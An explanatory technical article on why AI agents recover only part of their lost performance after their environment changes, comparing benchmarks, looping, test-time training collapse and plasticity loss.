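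ARC Prize points out that fixed rules and closed-ended goals don't represent the complexity of the real world. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the arrival of artificial general intelligence to GPT-6 Astra, the foundation declined to endorse the claim. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

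The levels also build on one another, so what an agent learns early in a game usually stays useful. Agents in other settings often have to abandon what they learned. In SWE-Shift, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on coding tasks dropped sharply when something relevant changed partway through. Coding tasks differ from puzzle games in many ways, so comparing the two benchmarks can't show how much of this drop comes from outdated knowledge. A more direct test would swap what two keys do, without warning, halfway through an ARC-AGI-3 game and count the extra actions the agent needs to recover.

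## Why adaptation often recovers only part of the loss

The best language models now learn ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, while TEMPO's walking robots regained at most half of the performance they lost under heavy loads. The two cases differ in what changed, what feedback the agents received, how long they had to adapt, and what they could update. Some agents recover only partly because they lack something they need, and others because their own updates harm their performance.

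### The cases side by side

Of the cases below, only TEMPO and JEPA-TTT have all three scores needed to calculate the share of the loss recovered. For DQN, the lowest score after the change replaces the unadapted score. The other rows list the missing score and the closest comparison.

| Case | What changed | Signal | Experience | What the agent could update | How much came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
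| DQN in a grid world | Obstacles began to move | True reward | 150 episodes | Weights | About 85% |
| TAVT, pushing with a robot arm | Goals outside the training region | Reward | 2 exploratory episodes | Estimate of the task | No unadapted score; 92% success, compared with 98% inside the region |
| AdA in XLand | New rules and goals | Observations and reward | Up to 13 attempts | Memory | No pre-shift score |
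| RMA, walking robot | Load, friction, motor strength | Sensor history | Half a second | Eight-number summary | No pre-shift score; closed 80% of the gap between a robust policy and one that knew the conditions |
| LocoFormer on TRON1 | Unfamiliar body | Sensor history | 5 seconds | Memory | No unadapted score; practice closed 69% of the gap to a specialist |
| TEMPO, walking robot | Loads or rocky ground | Values from an old critic | One update every 2.6 seconds | Policy weights | 24–49% |
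| JEPA-TTT | Physics | Prediction error | 500 episodes | Predictor weights | Reacher 51–62%, Two-Room and Cube 96–100%, PushT over 200% |
| Seven language models in a terminal | One undisclosed change | Command output | Up to 32 turns | Context | No unadapted score; success fell from 84% to 53% on Endless Terminals |
| GPT-4.1 on WebArena | Unfamiliar websites | Effects of its own clicks | About 7 million tokens per site | Written rules | No pre-shift score; success rose by 1 to 5 points |
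| EvoTest | Unfamiliar text adventure | Points and transcripts | 50 episodes | Instructions, notes and code | No pre-shift score; closed 40% of the gap to perfect play |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | Screen and progress through levels | One game at a time | Context | No pre-shift score; 100% of the maximum score |

Agents with more experience did not reliably recover more. RMA needed half a second because its training had covered nearly the same conditions, while TEMPO's policies had trained only on flat ground. But the table's rows differ in several columns at once, so they can't show which difference mattered.

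### Six causes and how to tell them apart

To isolate a cause, researchers can supply the one thing the agent may be missing and keep everything else the same.

| Possible cause | Intervention | Result where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few episodes to explore | Extend the budget | AdA kept improving for longer, but only after training on longer series |
| A misleading prior | Change the training tasks | Qwen3-8B's success on changed terminal tasks rose from 11% to 30% |
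| Failure to diagnose the change | Disclose it | The seven terminal models recovered 72% of their gap on average |
| A missing or wrong learning signal | Supply the true reward | Recovery still varied widely in the grid world |
| Lost memory | Retain it | JEPA-TTT's score rose from 0.289 to 0.729 |
| A harder environment | Train an expert there | On Reacher, the expert scored 0.999, so the task was no harder |

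A higher turn limit helps only if the agent uses the extra turns. On the changed terminal tasks, Singh and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took on average 1.4 to 2.2 more turns than on the original tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.20 and Mistral-Large-3 took less than one extra turn, although they failed far more often. These weaker models tended to repeat failed approaches and stop early, so a higher limit alone would probably not help them much.

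Agents sometimes recover only part of their loss even when they still receive the true reward. Wibowo and colleagues kept giving their three grid-world learners this reward after every change. When the agent's starting position moved from the bottom of the grid to the right-hand side, A2C ended at 81% success, the same as before. DQN fell from 96% to 29% and ended at 48%, recovering less than a third of its loss. When the obstacles began to move, DQN recovered about 85% of its loss and A2C only 7%. Each figure is an average of just five runs.

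Errors in a learned reward estimate can also lower an agent's score. In PushT, JEPA-TTT's reward head underestimated good outcomes, which were rare in its data. Only 114 of 90,300 validation images had a score of at least 0.5. When Zhang and colleagues trained another reward head on more balanced data, the planner's score under the original physics rose from 0.268 to 0.314, but the planner still never fully solved the task. The faulty estimate therefore explains only a small part of the low score.

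On Reacher, the expert scored almost perfectly, so the whole shortfall after adaptation, 0.24 for one change and 0.31 for the other, comes from the adaptation method or its limited data. The updates themselves did some harm. When Zhang and colleagues ran them without changing the physics, as another control, the score fell from almost 1 to 0.952 at best. If the updates lowered the score by as much under the new physics, they would account for 15% to 20% of the shortfall.

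The gains from separate interventions need not add up to the total loss. Suppose an agent scores 100 before a change and 40 after it. A hint alone raises its score to 80, and so does a larger budget alone, because either one lets the agent find the cause. With both, it scores 85. The two separate gains add up to 80 points, more than the 60 it lost. Researchers therefore have to test interventions together as well as one at a time.

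### Small errors over many steps

Many of these scores measure success on whole tasks, and a long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If 20 steps must all succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p²⁰.

| Success rate per step | Success rate over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A change in the environment lowers the agent's success rate per step from 99% to 90%, and adaptation raises it to 95%. The agent has recovered 56% of its loss on each step but only 34% of its loss on the whole task. The share recovered on the whole task can therefore understate how much the agent has improved on each step.

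Real errors are rarely independent. If an agent fails because of one false belief, such as a mistaken belief about where a file is stored, correcting it can fix every later step. Errors can also cause more errors. In the BOBA experiments, programming requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often.

Recovery also depends heavily on whether the agent notices when a step fails. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent notices every failure and gets a second, independent try, it completes 99% of steps. Its chance of completing 20 steps in a row then rises from 12% to 82%. The second try doesn't help if the agent repeats its mistake.

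### Why language agents stop improving

*TIDE* (2026) measures how often language agents repeat themselves in this way across 17 models and five environments. The environments did not change, so the results concern how agents learn during a task rather than how they respond to a shift.

A *loop* occurs when an agent's actions bring it back to the same state and it then immediately repeats them. The *loop ratio* is the share of all actions that belong to such repeats. If an agent tries a locked door five times and nothing changes, the last four attempts count, which gives a loop ratio of 80%. These are results from the grid game FrozenLake and the simulated shop WebShop:

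| Model | FrozenLake: success | FrozenLake: loop ratio | WebShop: success | WebShop: loop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6.0% | 63.3% | 6.6% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 59.0% | 32.0% | 15.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 37.7% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.0% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 0.2% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

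*TIDE* concludes that larger models in a family consistently loop less, but there are exceptions, such as the two Qwen3 models on FrozenLake. Tasks with more looping also had lower scores. This doesn't prove that looping caused the failures, since an agent that can't solve a task has more time to loop. Agents can also fail without looping, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on 57% of the WebShop tasks.

Another test removed the agent's record of earlier steps. Several models did better without the record in FrozenLake, where the current view contains everything the agent needs, but the record helped in WebShop, where the agent has to remember pages it has left. Most of the benefit of a longer record came from the five most recent turns. Memory helped far more on ARC-AGI-3, probably because the rules there are hidden.

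### Updates that make the agent worse

Weight updates during deployment can make a model worse without any visible sign. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) examined entropy minimization, which trains a model to be more confident about unlabelled data. When the examples in a batch were too similar, the model's confidence kept rising, but its accuracy, measured against the true labels, collapsed at two of the three learning rates tested. A robot's consecutive observations are also very similar, and Alfarra and colleagues found standard methods of this kind ineffective for walking.

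JEPA-TTT trained on observed outcomes, but one of its variants still made the agent worse. In Two-Room with the wave change, the variant that used each window only once, and only at block boundaries, averaged 0.427 over the deployment, compared with 0.557 for the frozen model. Repeating the same windows, for about five times as much training, raised the average to 0.672, so an agent can evidently plan worse with a partly corrected model than with an uncorrected one.

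The danger is greater when a model learns from its own output. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) studied language models that update some of their weights after every 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Each model read the beginning of a real book and then generated about 107,000 tokens. One copy of the model kept the updates from its own text, while another discarded them. Both copies then predicted later passages from the book.

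Keeping the updates increased prediction error by 3.01 nats per token for a model with 125 million parameters, 6.00 for one with 760 million and 0.40 for one with 3 billion. An increase of 3.01 nats means that the model gives the correct next token only about a twentieth of the probability, on a geometric average, that it would otherwise have given. Three controls help locate the cause:

- **A frozen writer.** In the two smaller models, over 98% of the damage disappeared when a frozen copy wrote the text and the learner still updated on it. In the smallest model, the learner's weights moved further from their starting point than in the harmful case, so the size of the updates was not the problem.
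- **The same text with and without updates.** Luo and colleagues gave degraded text to another copy of the smallest model. Reading it raised prediction error by 1.61 nats, and also updating on it raised the error by 3.87. Bad text therefore hurt while it was in the context, and the updates stored further damage in the weights.
- **Real text.** The same kind of update improved prediction when the model learned from text by people.

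The damage thus came mainly from a feedback loop, in which each update changed the text used for the next. Real text could interrupt this loop. When Luo and colleagues replaced 33 of the 105 generated chunks with real ones at even intervals, only 6% of the harm remained. When they grouped the same number of real chunks into bursts, about 60% remained.

An agent can still get stuck even though its environment also gives it text or images that it did not write, which should offer some protection. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) updated a small set of extra weights in language agents every five steps while the agents did household chores in ALFWorld. In failed episodes the agents soon began to repeat themselves, so later updates reinforced actions that had already failed.

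Their remedy gives less weight to repeated text. If a three-token phrase has appeared f times in earlier updates, its tokens get a weight of 1/(1 + f), with a minimum of 0.05. A phrase that has already appeared three times counts a quarter as much as a new one.

| Model on ALFWorld | No updates | Updates on all of its own text | Less weight on repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.9% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
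| Gemma-3-12B | 22.4% | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.7% | 53.1% | 55.7% |

Only Qwen3.5-9B's 5-point gain over no updates is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On SWE-bench Lite, where the software repairs are longer, updates with this weighting raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 57.8% to 62.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps an agent keep using abilities it already has, which fits with how little it helped the weakest model.

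A simpler safeguard is to restore the original weights from time to time. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, resetting every eight chunks reduced the damage from 3.01 to 0.18 nats, but kept only 44% of the benefit of learning from real text. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) instead resets a classifier when its predictions become suspiciously one-sided. Without labels, there is no way to tell whether the model has collapsed or the data really are one-sided, but resets improved performance even when the model had not collapsed.

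Luo and colleagues also tested each update on separate real text before keeping it. This check almost eliminated the damage in the two smaller models and preserved the benefit of real text. For methods that update all of a model's weights, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise recommends reliable feedback and a way to undo changes. But some agents may have no separate evidence for testing updates, and a robot may fall before it can undo one.

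### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. It differs from forgetting, since the network may still do its old task well. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Dohare and colleagues found that standard networks trained on long series of tasks eventually learned no better than a shallow network. Continually reinitializing a small fraction of little-used units preserved the ability to learn.

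In reinforcement learning, plasticity loss depends on the environment and on how the agent explores. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with noisy observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the observation noise. But in the most difficult noisy settings, the main problem was instability in the agent's estimates of future reward. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that how much plasticity PPO loses depends significantly on how much randomness the policy adds to its actions.

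TEMPO and JEPA-TTT update weights, so loss of plasticity can limit them. An agent that adapts only in context can't lose plasticity during deployment, because its weights stay fixed. Researchers can test for the problem by training the old network and a newly initialized one on the same data from the new environment. If the new network learns better, the old one may have lost plasticity, although its earlier knowledge could also be misleading in the new environment. Comparing the adapting model with the Reacher expert doesn't test this, because the expert trained on 3,000 episodes and the adapting model had only 500.

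### Limits of a model or its harness

Some apparent limits on adaptation were limits of a particular model or harness. On ARC-AGI-3, newer models and a harness that preserved their reasoning both raised scores sharply. The models in *TIDE* date from 2025 or earlier, and even among these, the DeepSeek and Gemini models hardly looped. On Endless Terminals, the gap between original and changed tasks ranged from 15 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 49 for GPT-OSS-120B. Both models faced the same changes, so the average gap across the seven models is not a limit on what language agents can do.

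This objection does not explain every shortfall. A better model still has to search when it can't yet tell which of several environments it is in. Recent models also struggle when something changes partway through a task. In SWE-Shift, giving agents current information about the environment and removing the old conversation helped, but did not solve the problem.
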